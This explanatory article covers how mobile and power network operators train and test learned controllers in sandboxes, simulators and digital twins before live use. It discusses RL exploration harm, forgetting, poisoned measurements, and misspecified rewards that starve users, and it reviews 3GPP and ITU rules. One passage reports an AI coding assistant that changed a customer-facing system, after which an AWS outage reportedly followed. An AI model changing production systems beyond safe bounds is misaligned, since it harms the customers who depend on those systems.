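# Training and testing AI models in sandboxes before they run on live networks

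## What sandboxed learning is and which network models need it

Sandboxed learning is the practice of training and testing a machine-learning model in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, before it can influence a live network, which carries real users' traffic or power. The sandbox can be a simulator, an emulator, a small test network or a digital twin, which is a virtual copy of a particular network that engineers keep up to date with measurements from the real one. Operators of telecom, data and power networks use learned models to forecast load, detect faults and set controls. A model that learns by trial and error makes some bad choices, and on a live network those choices degrade users' service. Most of the evidence on how to avoid this comes from mobile networks.

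### A program that puts mobile cells to sleep

A mobile operator usually covers the same ground with several frequency bands, and each band in an antenna sector is a cell. When demand is low, some cells are redundant, and switching them off saves power. Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues at Ericsson (2026) describe the usual mechanism in *Mobile Network Control with a World Model*. Coverage cells always stay on. A capacity cell goes to sleep when its utilization, the share of its radio resources in use, drops below one threshold, and it wakes when the coverage cell's utilization rises above another. Their baseline rule used thresholds of 10 and 25 percent and ran only from 1 to 7 a.m., as is standard in live networks.

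A fixed rule of this kind misses cells that are also idle at noon. A model that learned each cell's traffic pattern could find those extra idle hours. But if it put a cell to sleep at the wrong time, that cell's users would move to the cells that are still on, which may then become congested.

Much of the research on such programs uses Open RAN. The radio access network, or RAN, consists of the base stations and antennas that link phones to the rest of the network. Open RAN is a way to build a RAN from different makers' parts, with standard interfaces between them. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body founded in 2018, writes the specifications, which include two controllers on which an operator can install programs. The slower one runs rApps, whose control loops take a second or longer. The faster one runs xApps, which adjust the network within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. *RLOps* (Li, Thomas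 and colleagues, 2021) puts the upper limit for xApps at 500 milliseconds. Either kind can come from a third party, so an operator may be giving control of its radios to code that another company wrote and trained.

Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese operator with a nationwide Open RAN network, began work on its controllers in February 2023. That July it opened a research site in Yokosuka with emulators and a test radio network (Rakuten Mobile, 2023). NICT, the government research institute that commissioned part of the work, lists switching cells and carriers on and off among the project's possible uses. By February 2024 the team had a model that interpreted traffic patterns and chose energy-saving policies. An rApp passed each policy to an xApp, which changed the antenna configuration. Rakuten Symphony (2024), the group's software company, reported savings of almost 25 percent "under optimal conditions".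 The controller platform went into nationwide commercial use in May 2025, when Rakuten Symphony (2025) expected it to save 15 to 20 percent in future. Rakuten Symphony's *Rakuten Mobile Receives World First Level 4 Autonomy Validation* (2026) gives an estimate of around 20 percent for the live network.

These are the company's own figures, and none of its four announcements describes the tests that the model had to pass between Yokosuka and the live network. The omission matters because a bad policy might reach more than 64,000 large cell sites, the number given in TelecomTV's *Rakuten Mobile turns to its RIC for energy-efficiency gains*. Kanukolanu (2026), Rakuten Symphony's head of sales, argues in *Telecom has reached Level 4 autonomy in live networks* that this degree of autonomy requires a digital twin to check every action beforehand, but does not say that Rakuten Mobile's own system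 includes one.

In *Energy Implications of AI for mobile operators* (2026), GSMA, the operators' trade association, puts energy savings from AI in live deployments at 5 to 15 percent and places most operators at an early stage. Reported savings tend to be higher in research prototypes. Liang, Al-Tahmeesschi and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable machine learning-based approaches for energy saving in densely deployed Open RAN*, reported savings of over 50 percent from xApps that control up to six radio units. The baselines differ, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure how much a sandbox overstates a model's savings.

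### Models that predict and models that act

Operators use learned models for many other jobs. Deutsche Telekom has a live agent that monitors its mobile network and helps troubleshoot it, according to Geelen. The Finnish operator Elisa says AI automation has cut its network incidents by over 80 percent (Tomás, 2026, *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%*). Verizon and Ericsson have used rApps on a live network to shape cells and steer traffic between them, raising one measure of download throughput by up to 8.9 percent (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout*). T-Mobile's system made more than 11,000 capacity adjustments in 12 cities during the 2026 World Cup (Tomás, 2026, *T-Mobile uses AI to reshape network investment and resilience*).

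Some of these models only predict. A fault detector raises an alarm, but an engineer decides what to do and may notice that the alarm is false. Other models, such as T-Mobile's system, change the network directly. Whether a model only predicts or also acts can depend on what the operator connects to it. A traffic forecast may simply appear on a planner's screen, whereas Rakuten's rApps use their forecasts to decide which equipment to idle, without a person approving each decision. Blackman (2026), in *AI-RAN cases start to stack (Telco Diary)*, finds that people set the limits in advance at both Rakuten and T-Mobile.

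An engineer can test a prediction by comparing it with the record of what happened. An action is harder to test this way, because it changes what happens next and the record covers only the actions that the operator took. Bouton and colleagues encountered this problem with six months of data from 150 sectors of a live network. They trained two kinds of model to predict the state of the network, then used each to predict the effect of switching off a capacity cell that the operator had left on. The correct utilization was zero, because a cell that is off carries no traffic. The conventional model predicted roughly the utilization in the record, as if the cell were still on. A redesigned model, which treats on/off variables separately, gave the correct answer. The two models had about the same average prediction error on the live data, so an operator who compared only their accuracy would have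 had no reason to reject the conventional one.

Models that act on the network need a sandbox, including any forecasting model whose output drives a control. If a forecast is only used by a human planner, testing the model on recorded data may well be enough.

### Supervised learning and reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, the model trains on examples with known answers. For a traffic forecast, each example might pair the last two days of measurements with the traffic in the following hour. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the gap between its outputs and the answers, commonly measured as the mean squared error. The method needs these answers, but for many control problems in a radio network, nobody has recorded the best action or even knows what it was, as Ericsson's *Online and offline Reinforcement Learning* points out.

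Reinforcement learning (RL) does without them. The learner, or agent, tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each. Bouton and colleagues trained one such agent in a simulator as a rival to their own controller, and it shows the parts clearly:

- The **state** is what the agent observes. Here it was eleven numbers, among them the utilization and throughput of each band and the time of day.
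- The **action** is what it may do: once an hour, set the capacity cell on or off.
- The **reward** favoured sleep and carried a large penalty whenever a cell slept and throughput in the coverage cell then fell too low.
- The **policy** is the rule that picks an action for each state. Training is a search for a better policy.

The agent does not simply chase the next reward. In the standard formulation, which Li and colleagues set out, the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

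G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ a discount factor, normally between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that switching a cell off at four o'clock saves power for an hour and causes congestion at five. With γ near 1 the congestion counts almost in full, and with γ near 0 the agent all but ignores it. The engineers choose γ, and they choose the penalty too. Bouton and colleagues tried penalties of 40, 60 and 100, and this changed how aggressively the agent put cells to sleep.

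The agent has to put a cell to sleep at two in the afternoon at least once to learn whether doing so is safe. Exploration means trying actions to learn their effects, even when they do not currently look best, and it takes many attempts. The agent in the Ericsson simulator trained for about 20,000 steps of one hour each. On a real cell, that would be more than two years of hourly decisions, many of them poor.

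### Offline training, online learning and the live network

In machine learning, "online" means only that the model keeps updating, from new data or from the results of its own actions. The word is confusing because it also suggests a connection to the live network, but those actions can take place entirely inside a simulator.

**Offline training** uses previously recorded data, and the model doesn't interact with any environment while it trains. Supervised models usually learn this way, and RL agents can too. The training itself puts no users at risk, but the range of actions in the data limits the result. Ericsson describes an operator whose sleep thresholds had always been fixed. The team wanted to set them dynamically, but the records contained no variation to learn from, so it had to run experiments on the live network.

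The same shortage affects evaluation. When Bouton and colleagues replayed a week of live data, their controller recommended between 11 and 18 hours of cell sleep a day, compared with 4.5 under the existing rule. They could not tell how this would have affected users' throughput, because nobody had carried out the actions. They instead assumed the worst case, in which all of a sleeping cell's load moves to one coverage cell. The share of samples with that cell more than 60 percent full then rose from 0.4 percent to between 1.1 and 2.2 percent, an increase they call "potentially risky". They have not yet run the controller on a live network.

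**Online learning in a sandbox** lets the agent explore freely. The Norwegian operator Telenor has trained an energy-saving agent through millions of attempts in a simulator. Telenor's *How can AI agents ensure a self-driving and more sustainable future* gives preliminary results of 3 percent extra energy saving and 17 percent fewer breaches of a 20 Mbit/s throughput floor. When Telenor announced the work with Ericsson in March 2025, the energy saving was up to 4 percent for the radio units, on top of the power-saving features already in use. Both savings come from simulation, and they are modest next to Telenor's results from a simpler method on real sites. In a five-week trial, an algorithm that configured the network for the coming week's expected traffic doubled or even tripled the time in power-saving mode, according to Telenor. The comparison is loose because time in power-saving mode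 is not a measure of energy saved.

**Online learning on the live network** is the setting that worries operators. Ericsson's comparison of the methods describes exploration there as "typically deemed too risky to be of practical value", but adds that some traffic, such as services with no guaranteed quality, can tolerate it. The advantage of online learning is that the agent can keep adapting as the network changes, whereas offline training produces a fixed policy.

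Real projects mix these settings. Ericsson suggests one approach in which engineers train a first version online in a simulator or digital twin, refine it offline on data from the live network, and then deploy it. If engineers freeze the model at deployment, it acts on the live network but stops learning, so users still face any mistakes the trained policy makes but avoid those typical of a model early in training.

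### Where the idea of a sandbox came from

The term comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecom standards. Its 2019 architecture for machine learning in networks, Recommendation Y.3172, defined a machine learning sandbox as an environment where models "can be trained, tested and their effects on the network evaluated". The last part of that definition goes beyond ordinary model testing, since a file of recorded data cannot supply it. (A regulatory sandbox is something else: a legal arrangement in which a regulator lets firms try a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed.)

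The 2019 document showed the sandbox as little more than a box in a diagram. Wilhelmi, Carrascosa and colleagues (2020), in *Usage of Network Simulators in Machine-Learning-Assisted 5G/6G Networks*, noted that its functions "remain unspecified" and proposed using network simulators in it. A simulator could train a model, generate data that the live network lacks, and show how a proposed change would affect the rest of the network. In June 2020 Wilhelmi presented a design to an ITU group in *Machine Learning Sandbox for future networks including IMT-2020*, and a month later ITU (2020) published it under the same title as a non-binding specification. Recommendation Y.3181 followed in 2022. Its draft, ITU's *Architectural framework for Machine Learning Sandbox in future networks including IMT-2020* (2022), repeats the 2019 definition and adds formal requirements. Two of the draft's five named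 contacts, Francesc Wilhelmi and Vishnu Ram, also co-wrote the 2020 paper on simulators, so the agreement among these documents comes from a small group of people and is not independent confirmation.

In the paper, Wilhelmi and colleagues also ran a test on two real neighbouring Wi-Fi networks that interfered with each other. They first modelled the networks in a simulator, where a multi-armed bandit, a simple form of RL that repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options, tried different transmit powers. Throughput was unstable while the bandit explored, and then both networks settled most often on 7 dBm, far below the default of 23 dBm. The simulator predicted an average throughput gain of 88 percent. When the researchers set the real devices to 7 dBm, throughput rose by 76 percent on one network and 94 percent on the other.

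The agreement is close, and no real user experienced the unstable phase, but this was a single test of one fixed setting on two networks. The same researchers warn that simulators reproduce the higher-level protocols well but can fail on physical matters such as radio propagation and energy consumption, and a cell-sleep program depends on both. Bouton and colleagues reported hours of sleep but did not estimate the energy saved, because that depends heavily on the hardware and on how each operator configures it.

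## What can go wrong when a model learns on a live network

When Wilhelmi and colleagues' bandit algorithm tried out transmit powers in a simulator, throughput was unstable for a while. On a live network, that instability would affect customers. In the introduction to its sandbox draft, ITU assumes that service gets worse during a "transitory regime" before the model settles. It adds that a fast-changing network may never reach the stable period in which the model should make up for that loss.

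### Poor service early in training

An RL agent that starts from scratch has arbitrary parameters, so its first decisions are little better than guesses. *OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) measured the effect on a small 4G and 5G testbed using network slicing, in which an operator divides one physical network into several virtual ones. Each slice gets a share of the radio, transport and computing resources and must meet the performance set in a service-level agreement. The testbed's three slices carried augmented reality, video streaming and remote control of devices. A rule-based controller never broke the agreements. The violation rate of an RL agent without safety mechanisms could exceed 30 percent while the agent learned, even though its reward penalized violations. Such a penalty cannot prevent the first violations, because the agent has to incur it before it can learn to avoid it.

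The learning period can also be very long. Liu and colleagues' agents usually needed up to 100,000 decisions to converge, even after first learning to imitate the rule-based controller. Each decision took five seconds on the testbed, so this meant six days at most. Operational mobile networks usually take 15 minutes or more to collect measurements and change settings. At 15 minutes per decision, 100,000 decisions would take almost three years.

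A live network is also a poor place to gather training data. *A Software Architecture for Seamless Simulated to Real Testbed Transition* (Herrera, Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can observe and vary much less there than in a simulator, and that collecting comprehensive data may disrupt service.

### The cost of exploration

A trained agent can still do harm if it keeps exploring. In a common scheme, the agent usually follows its policy but picks a random action with a small fixed probability, called the exploration rate.

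Suppose that a controller acts once a second, the pace of the slowest xApps, and explores 5 percent of the time. It makes 86,400 decisions a day, of which 4,320 are exploratory. Assume that one exploratory action in ten harms service and that service takes ten seconds to recover. The 432 harmful actions would then cause 72 degraded minutes a day if their effects never overlapped. Some do overlap. If a new harmful action during a recovery simply restarts the ten seconds, the degraded time in minutes per day is

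D = 1,440 × [1 − (1 − εh)ʳ]

where ε is the exploration rate, h the harmful share and r the recovery time in seconds. The part in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the last r seconds contained a harmful action. With the numbers above, D is about 70 minutes. The values of h and r are illustrative, so the table varies each assumption in turn.

| Exploration rate | Harmful share | Recovery time | Degraded time per day |
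|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10 s | 70 min |
| 1% | 10% | 10 s | 14 min |
| 10% | 10% | 10 s | 138 min |
| 5% | 1% | 10 s | 7 min |
| 5% | 50% | 10 s | 322 min |
| 5% | 10% | 1 s | 7 min |
| 5% | 10% | 60 s | 374 min |
| 5% | 10% | 300 s | 1,120 min |

In the last row, users have degraded service for almost 19 hours a day. A harmful action occurs every 200 seconds on average, often before the network has recovered from the previous one. Engineers can choose the exploration rate, but the recovery time depends largely on the network.

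Cutting the exploration rate slows learning. Suppose a service must be in good condition 99.999 percent of the time, which leaves 0.86 seconds a day for degradation. If 10 percent of exploratory actions are harmful and the service takes ten seconds to recover from each of those, the controller could explore less than once a day on average. It would need 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, to try as many exploratory actions as the original controller tries in one day.

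The formula is optimistic in assuming that the network always recovers in the same time. Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, simulated a case where it may not recover at all. A proxy distributes web requests among servers, some of which are occasionally slow. If a request has not finished within a timeout, the proxy sends a duplicate to another server. Every half second, an RL agent sets the timeout to between 3 and 300 milliseconds or turns duplication off. A short timeout speeds up more slow requests, but the added load lengthens queues, so more requests miss the timeout and are duplicated. When the agent learned without safeguards, the delay of the slowest 5 percent of requests could grow without bound.

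The operator also has to let the agent explore more than once. In the same simulation, an agent that explored only at the start failed to handle new kinds of load, so it had to explore again for each one. Hamadanian and colleagues found that the alternative of constant low-level exploration produced poor policies and was hard to tune.

### What continued training cost and gained in ColO-RAN

In *ColO-RAN*, Polese, Bonati and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off on a running network emulated on Colosseum, which links real software-defined radios through artificial radio channels. Seven base stations took the positions of real ones in central Rome and served 42 users, six per station. Each station had three slices, for video, sensors and messages that need low delay. An xApp divided the station's 50 blocks of radio capacity among the slices and chose one of three scheduling rules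 for each.

The researchers first trained the agent offline on data from more than 73 hours of experiments, in which each video user requested 4 Mbit/s and the other users less than 0.1 Mbit/s each. The agent converged after 17,460 steps. They then changed the traffic so that every user requested 1.5 Mbit/s, and let the agent continue training while it controlled a base station. It converged again after another 12,360 steps, about 30 percent fewer than in the offline training. The online training still took longer, because the agent could explore 45 network configurations at once offline but only one on the running network.

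While the agent explored, the video slice's throughput fell below its level before retraining and became more variable. It improved once the agent found good settings and was best after exploration stopped. Polese and colleagues show the loss as a shift in the distribution of throughput and give no single figure.

On the new traffic, the retrained agent's 80th-percentile throughput per cell was 2 Mbit/s higher than that of an agent trained only offline. This is a large improvement, since six users together requested 9 Mbit/s. On the old traffic, the two agents performed about equally.

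The 2 Mbit/s difference probably shouldn't be attributed to live training alone, though. The retrained agent started from a version with a reduced set of actions, while the offline agent it was compared with had the full set, which may explain part of the difference. The 80th percentile also measures a cell's better moments, so it is little guide to its worst ones.

The researchers then continued the training on an indoor testbed with one base station and three smartphones. The new radio conditions disturbed the agent less than the change of traffic had. An operator deciding when to retrain might therefore watch for new traffic patterns first, although two environments are weak evidence for a general rule. Polese and colleagues conclude that an operator may be unable to tolerate such training on a production network.

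### Learning from data that the model has shaped

A controller affects the data it is later trained on. When the cell-sleep program puts a capacity cell to sleep at two in the afternoon, the cell's record for that hour shows no traffic. If engineers retrain the traffic model on these records without marking when the cell was off, the model learns to predict no demand for the cell at that hour, and the program becomes more likely to put it to sleep again. Even if demand doubled, the record would still show no traffic because the users have moved to the coverage cell, so each round of training would appear to confirm the last.

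A milder form of this problem affects any agent that settles on a policy. In the ColO-RAN experiments, the agent at first chose all the configurations about equally often but came to strongly favour a few. Once an agent does this, most new data describe those few configurations. If traffic changes and another configuration becomes better, the agent has little recent evidence of it. If engineers then train a new model offline on the first agent's records, its training data will have the same gap.

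### Forgetting rare conditions

A neural network uses the same parameters for every condition it has learned. If recent examples all come from ordinary weekdays, each update fits the parameters to weekdays and may degrade what the model learned earlier about storms or full stadiums. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. An operator may not notice it until the rare condition returns, because performance on ordinary days can still look excellent.

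The clearest demonstration of forgetting comes from outside networking. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of RL agent to park a simulated car. The agents practised four layouts of parking space in turn, for 500,000 steps each. Two lost much of their skill at the first layout soon after the second began. The third kept it until about step 1.25 million. It drew its training examples from a replay buffer, a store of its last million experiences, and forgot the first layout as newer experiences displaced the old ones.

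When Nolle and colleagues instead mixed the four layouts at random, all three agents learned them about as well as agents that trained on one layout alone. So the agents had enough capacity to learn all four, and the order of the training caused the forgetting. Engineers can mix conditions this way in a sandbox if they know which ones to include, but on a live network, conditions come in whatever order they happen.

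One standard remedy for forgetting penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. Nolle and colleagues tried it on one of the two agents that had forgotten quickly. At its best setting, it reduced the average drop in success on earlier layouts only from 90 to 76 percentage points.

Replay is also only a partial solution. Hamadanian and colleagues tried four ways of filling the replay buffer on their web-request task, and each did poorly under some pattern of load. A small buffer lost examples of old loads. A very large one contained so few examples of a new load that the agent struggled to learn it. Combining a large and a small buffer solved both problems, but when a load returned after a long absence, the agent had forgotten it. A separate buffer for each load handled that case but did less well when a new load appeared late in training.

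Radio data make the problem harder. According to *RANPilot* (2026), which describes a system for adapting Open RAN models to change, informative patterns are so sparse that ordinary ones dominate a simple replay of past data. Supervised models that keep learning can also forget. *inRAN* (2026) cautions that recent live data are often limited and biased, and that updating a model that predicts network performance with them can reduce its accuracy on what it learned earlier.

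The ColO-RAN agent is a partial counterexample, since it still handled the old traffic after retraining. But this was an easier test than remembering a condition that appears once a year, because the old traffic had made up all of the agent's original training and the retraining was short.

### Several learners sharing one network

RL is easiest when the agent is the only thing that changes the network. If a second agent is learning on the same cells, an action's result can change from one week to the next because the second agent's policy has changed. Each agent may also attribute to its own action an effect that the other caused. The two could keep adjusting to each other without settling. Open RAN makes these problems more likely because an operator can install xApps from companies that never tested them together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of the field,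 lists conflicting agents as a failure mode.

Agents that choose independently can also request more capacity in total than the base station has. Liu and colleagues gave each slice its own agent and tried scaling every request down until the total fit. The slices used slightly less capacity, 18.2 percent instead of 20.2, but the average violation rate was 3.66 percent. Each agent had requested roughly what its slice needed, so scaling down left some slices short. The violation rate was zero when the agents and the network's resource managers adjusted the requests together.

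### Faulty or poisoned measurements

Live measurements can arrive late, irregularly or not at all. Polese and colleagues blanked out random entries when training the part of their xApp that compresses the measurements, so that it could still summarize the network's state from incomplete reports.

A false value is harder to handle than a missing one. Suppose a faulty counter reports low congestion on a busy cell. A controller with a fixed policy makes bad decisions only until someone repairs the counter. A learning controller also calculates its reward from such measurements, so during the fault it receives high rewards for actions that overload the cell. It keeps favoring those actions after the repair, until enough correct data has corrected its policy.

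An attacker could exploit the same mechanism by falsifying reports from phones or base stations. False reports that make harmful actions look successful could teach the controller a bad policy, even if the attacker has no access to the controller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* includes manipulated measurements among the threats to RL in Open RAN and lists anomaly detection and training on adversarial examples as countermeasures.

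### A reward that omits something users need

An agent can also learn what its engineers asked for and still serve users badly. Liu and colleagues adapted an existing RL method, OnRL, to minimize resource use in their slices. In its original form, it gave every slice the minimum resources, so the slices missed their agreed performance. They had to add the service requirements to the reward to make a useful comparison. Even then, the agent had a violation rate of 15.4 percent.

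Other omissions are less obvious than that one, because what users care about may be impossible to measure where the controller runs. The base stations in ColO-RAN could not measure delay directly, so the xApp's reward used the amount of data waiting in the transmission buffer instead. Delay usually rises with the amount of waiting data, but a delay that arises elsewhere, such as in the operator's core network, would not fill the buffer, so the reward would stay high.

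A reward based on totals can also lead a model to neglect some users. Phones at the edge of coverage need more radio capacity for each bit, so a controller that maximizes a cell's total throughput has an incentive to serve them poorly. Differences in the reward's scale can cause similar neglect, even when the reward leaves nothing out. In one of Hamadanian and colleagues' experiments with real traffic records, delays were orders of magnitude larger in busy periods than in quiet ones, so the agent's training concentrated on the busy periods and it performed poorly in the quiet ones.

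Training in a sandbox doesn't correct a bad reward, since the agent would learn the same policy there. But it lets engineers see that the policy starves simulated users before it reaches real ones, provided they measure more than the reward.

### Incidents on commercial networks

No operator appears to have publicly blamed an outage or a loss of service on a controller that was learning on its commercial network. Reports of AI-related outages concern other uses of AI. Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026) describes a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud unit in December 2025, reportedly after engineers let an AI coding assistant change a system that customers used. The assistant was not learning to control a network by trial and error.

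The lack of public cases is weak evidence that live learning is safe. Few operators have probably tried it, given the risks Ericsson describes. Engineers still check much of what AI proposes. At AT&T, AI agents prepare repairs for engineers to review, and the company's technology chief, Jeremy Legg, says full AI control of network operations is years away (EconoTimes' *AT&T, T-Mobile Expand AI Network Tasks* relays Legg's remarks from Reuters). Operators also disclose little about what causes outages, so the public might never find out if a learning controller caused one. Verizon attributed one outage only to "a software issue", as Fierce Network's *Is four nines the new five nines?* complains.

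### The case for learning on the live network

Still, there are good reasons to want a model that learns in service. A frozen policy can't adapt when the network changes. Hamadanian and colleagues found that request rates at a large web company shifted smoothly, abruptly or with no pattern, sometimes within a single day. Recorded data can't fully replace live experience because they lack the consequences of untried actions, as in Ericsson's case of the fixed sleep thresholds. Simulators can try those actions but get some of the consequences wrong, an error that an agent avoids by learning from the live network.

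The gain can be large. Liu and colleagues trained their agents directly on the testbed, with protections that kept violations close to zero throughout. After training, the agents met every service agreement with about 20 percent of the available resources, while the rule-based controller needed 52 percent. A controller that estimated the slices' performance with formulas used 59 percent and still broke some agreements, because the formulas described the network poorly.

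But this study and ColO-RAN both trained their agents in test environments rather than on networks with paying customers, and the agents adapted well to those environments. The ColO-RAN researchers changed the traffic themselves, so they knew what had changed, and the agent learned the new pattern in an emulator. An operator that detects a similar shift could reproduce it in a sandbox and retrain there without disrupting service for users. The argument for learning on the live network is therefore strongest for changes that the operator has not noticed or cannot reproduce.

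## The steps before deployment and what the standards require

An operator that retrains a model in a sandbox still has to decide when the model can return to the live network. Three standards bodies address parts of this decision. 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, covers the model's whole life from training to service. ITU describes the sandbox, and the O-RAN Alliance has a rule about which kind of training comes first. Most of the detailed requirements cover what the software must be able to do, so an operator can own compliant software without using all of those capabilities.

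### 3GPP's five steps

3GPP's specification for managing learned models is TS 28.105. ETSI, 3GPP's European member, published the October 2025 edition as *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). It is part of Release 19, a set of 5G specifications. 3GPP calls whoever requests a piece of work the consumer, which can be the operator or another program in the network. It calls the software that carries out the work the producer. "Inference" means running a trained model to get its outputs.

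| Step | Who acts | Result | Wording of the main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The operator requests a model, or the training software starts by itself. The software trains the model and validates it on data held back for the purpose. | A model with an identifier or version number, and its scores on both sets of data | "shall" |
| Testing | Testing software runs the model on data it has not seen. | A report of success or failure, with the model's output for each example | "shall" |
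| Emulated inference | Emulation software runs the model in an imitation of the network. | A report on how the model performed there | "should" |
| Deployment | The operator requests loading, or sets a policy under which the software loads models by itself. | A model loaded into the part of the network that will use it | "shall" |
| Inference | The model runs on the live network and the operator monitors it. | Predictions or decisions, and evaluations of them | "shall" for evaluation, "should" for switching the model off |

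A model that does not perform well enough in any of the first three steps goes back to training. The training software may use all, some or none of the data that the operator suggests, and may add other data.

3GPP uses "shall" for mandatory requirements and "should" for recommendations. A typical requirement is that the software "shall have a capability" to let the operator request a test. A vendor must supply that function to comply, but the operator doesn't have to request a test.

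The measures that 3GPP lists for the testing step all compare a model's outputs with known answers. They are accuracy, precision, recall, F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and three ways of averaging a model's errors. A vendor can add others, but the listed measures suit models that predict. Both of the models that Ericsson compared could have passed a test of this kind, even though one predicted traffic on a cell that was off. An operator would be more likely to notice that fault in the next step, when the model runs in an imitation of the network.

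### Emulation is still optional

Emulation was optional in Release 18, the previous set of specifications, according to an overview on 3GPP's website by Yao, Al-kanani and Mwanje of Intel, NEC and Nokia. They described four phases, with testing as part of training. Release 19 makes testing a separate step but keeps the exemption almost word for word: emulation is "considered optional and can be skipped in the ML model lifecycle".

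ETSI's edition of the 3GPP specification warns that a model's performance in service is hard to predict because the training environment differs from the live network, and that applying a trained or tested model directly "may negatively impact the production network". Release 19 therefore recommends that operators be able to choose among several emulation environments and set the scope and duration of each run. Nokia's *Rel 19 Input to draftCR TS28.105 Update AIML emulation environment* (2025) proposed wording for this choice two months before the October edition.

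The exemption from emulation makes sense for a model that only produces forecasts for a planner to read. But 3GPP wrote the lifecycle for all learning methods together, and the exemption also covers models that act. Emulation is the only step before deployment designed to show what such a model's actions do to a network.

### What Release 19 adds for reinforcement learning

3GPP was already working on reinforcement learning (RL) in 2024, when a study draft included a heading for exploration (3GPP, 2024). The adopted text distinguishes offline mode, in which the agent trains on an existing dataset, from online mode, in which it learns by acting on a live part of the network or a simulated environment and applies what it learns in real time.

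The specification also adds controls that an operator should have over training. The following example uses invented numbers to show how they work for the agent that puts capacity cells to sleep.

The operator first chooses the type of environment, simulated or live, and its scope. The scope can be a list of network nodes, a geographical area, such as the sectors of one suburb, or a time window. It should include equipment that the agent doesn't control but may affect, which for the cell-sleep agent means the coverage cells.

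Next, the operator can specify "the configuration range that the RL agent is allowed to explore". For example, the operator might let the agent try only sleep thresholds between 5 and 15 percent utilization. This rules out extreme settings but does not guarantee safe ones, since a threshold that works at 3 a.m. may cause congestion at 5 p.m.

For training on a live network, the operator can also state how much degradation it will tolerate, as a lower limit, an acceptable range or a maximum rate of deterioration. For example, it might require throughput in the coverage cell to stay above 20 Mbit/s. Training can continue while the network meets the requirement. If it does not, the training software can fall back, for example by handing control to a method without RL, returning to the previous time step or ending the training. This control works only after measurements show a problem, so on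 a network that reports every 15 minutes, users could have poor service for most of that time before the software reacts.

All eight RL requirements in ETSI's edition are recommendations. The data structure that carries an operator's RL requirements has four optional fields: the type of environment, its scope, the equipment that actions may affect, and the performance requirements. It has no field for the permitted range of settings.

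A bigger difficulty is a note in the same clause, "RL in online mode is not supported in current release specifications." An agent that trains only on recorded data does not explore, so the limits on exploration have little effect under Release 19. 3GPP may have prepared them for a later release, but it doesn't explain the mismatch. Read literally, the note also excludes an agent that learns by trial and error in a simulator, as Telenor's does, because 3GPP's definition of an RL environment includes simulated ones.

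The note excludes live learning from the specification for now, which is sensible because an agent that learns on the target network has the most opportunity to cause harm and would go through the fewest checks. 3GPP expects that testing and emulation may not happen as separate steps for such an agent, and that new versions of its model may deploy automatically.

3GPP lets the vendor define the states, actions and rewards. An agent whose reward omits something users need, like those that starved their slices of resources, could therefore meet every RL requirement in the specification. The operator can name the performance measures it cares about, and the vendor may consider these when designing the reward.

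This part of the specification is still changing. A later 3GPP change request, *Rel 19 CR TS 28.105 Fixing use case ambiguities and descriptions*, proposes adding explicit assumptions about where the RL clause applies. In 2026, contributor ruiyue updated the accompanying data model to version 19.5.0 in *Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest version in R19*. Work on the next release has begun with 3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning (AI/ML) management Phase 3* (2025).

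### ITU's requirements for the sandbox

3GPP asks for an emulation environment without describing how to build one. ITU's Recommendation Y.3181, published in September 2022, comes closer to describing one. An operator could use the ITU sandbox for 3GPP's emulation step or as the simulated environment for an RL agent, but it would have to connect the ITU and 3GPP designs itself. 3GPP's TS 28.105 lists only 3GPP documents as references, so it does not cite Y.3181.

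The July 2022 draft of Y.3181 contains 26 requirements in four groups. Twenty have the wording "is required to" and six "is recommended to".

| Group | Required | Recommended | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | 5 | 2 | Required: checks that the simulators work correctly. Recommended: attention to the quality of the simulated data |
| Operation | 9 | 0 | Testing several models at once, including their combined effect on the network |
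| Communication | 5 | 0 | Transferring trained models out of the sandbox |
| Metadata | 1 | 4 | Required: descriptions of the simulation environments. Recommended: isolation between evaluations for different networks |

Under ITU's definitions, a vendor must meet every "required" item in Y.3181, without deviation, to claim that its sandbox conforms to the standard. It doesn't have to meet any of the "recommended" items. Neither kind is mandatory for a vendor that makes no such claim.

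Several of the requirements address problems that arise when models learn on a live network. Testing several models together could reveal two controllers that work against each other. The sandbox must also support techniques that make models more robust. ITU's examples include simulating failures and rare scenarios, which a model learning in service may forget or never encounter.

### One model's path through the sandbox

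ITU's design has three main parts. The simulated network imitates the equipment and the applications that use it. The simulation manager designs, starts and monitors the simulators. The evaluation pipeline contains the model, receives measurements from the simulated network and sends the model's outputs back. An orchestrator in the operator's management system controls the sandbox from outside.

The cell-sleep agent might pass through them as follows:

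1. The orchestrator asks the sandbox which simulators are available. The sandbox can search trusted outside collections and return a list with details such as running time and accuracy. The orchestrator narrows the list to suit the task, and the operator picks a configuration.
2. The simulation manager works out what the task needs, here cells on two frequency bands and users who move between them, then installs and starts the simulators. One could be ns-3, a widely used network simulator.
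3. The manager runs basic checks on the installation, and the orchestrator decides whether the results are acceptable.
4. The agent trains. The pipeline passes it the simulated utilization of each cell and returns its on/off decisions to the simulated network. The manager may compress the trained model to fit the equipment that will run it, and sends it to the orchestrator.
5. The orchestrator requests an evaluation. The manager applies the model's decisions in the simulated network, converts the raw logs into figures such as average throughput, and reports back. The report can be a simple pass or fail, a reliability percentage or a set of KPIs.

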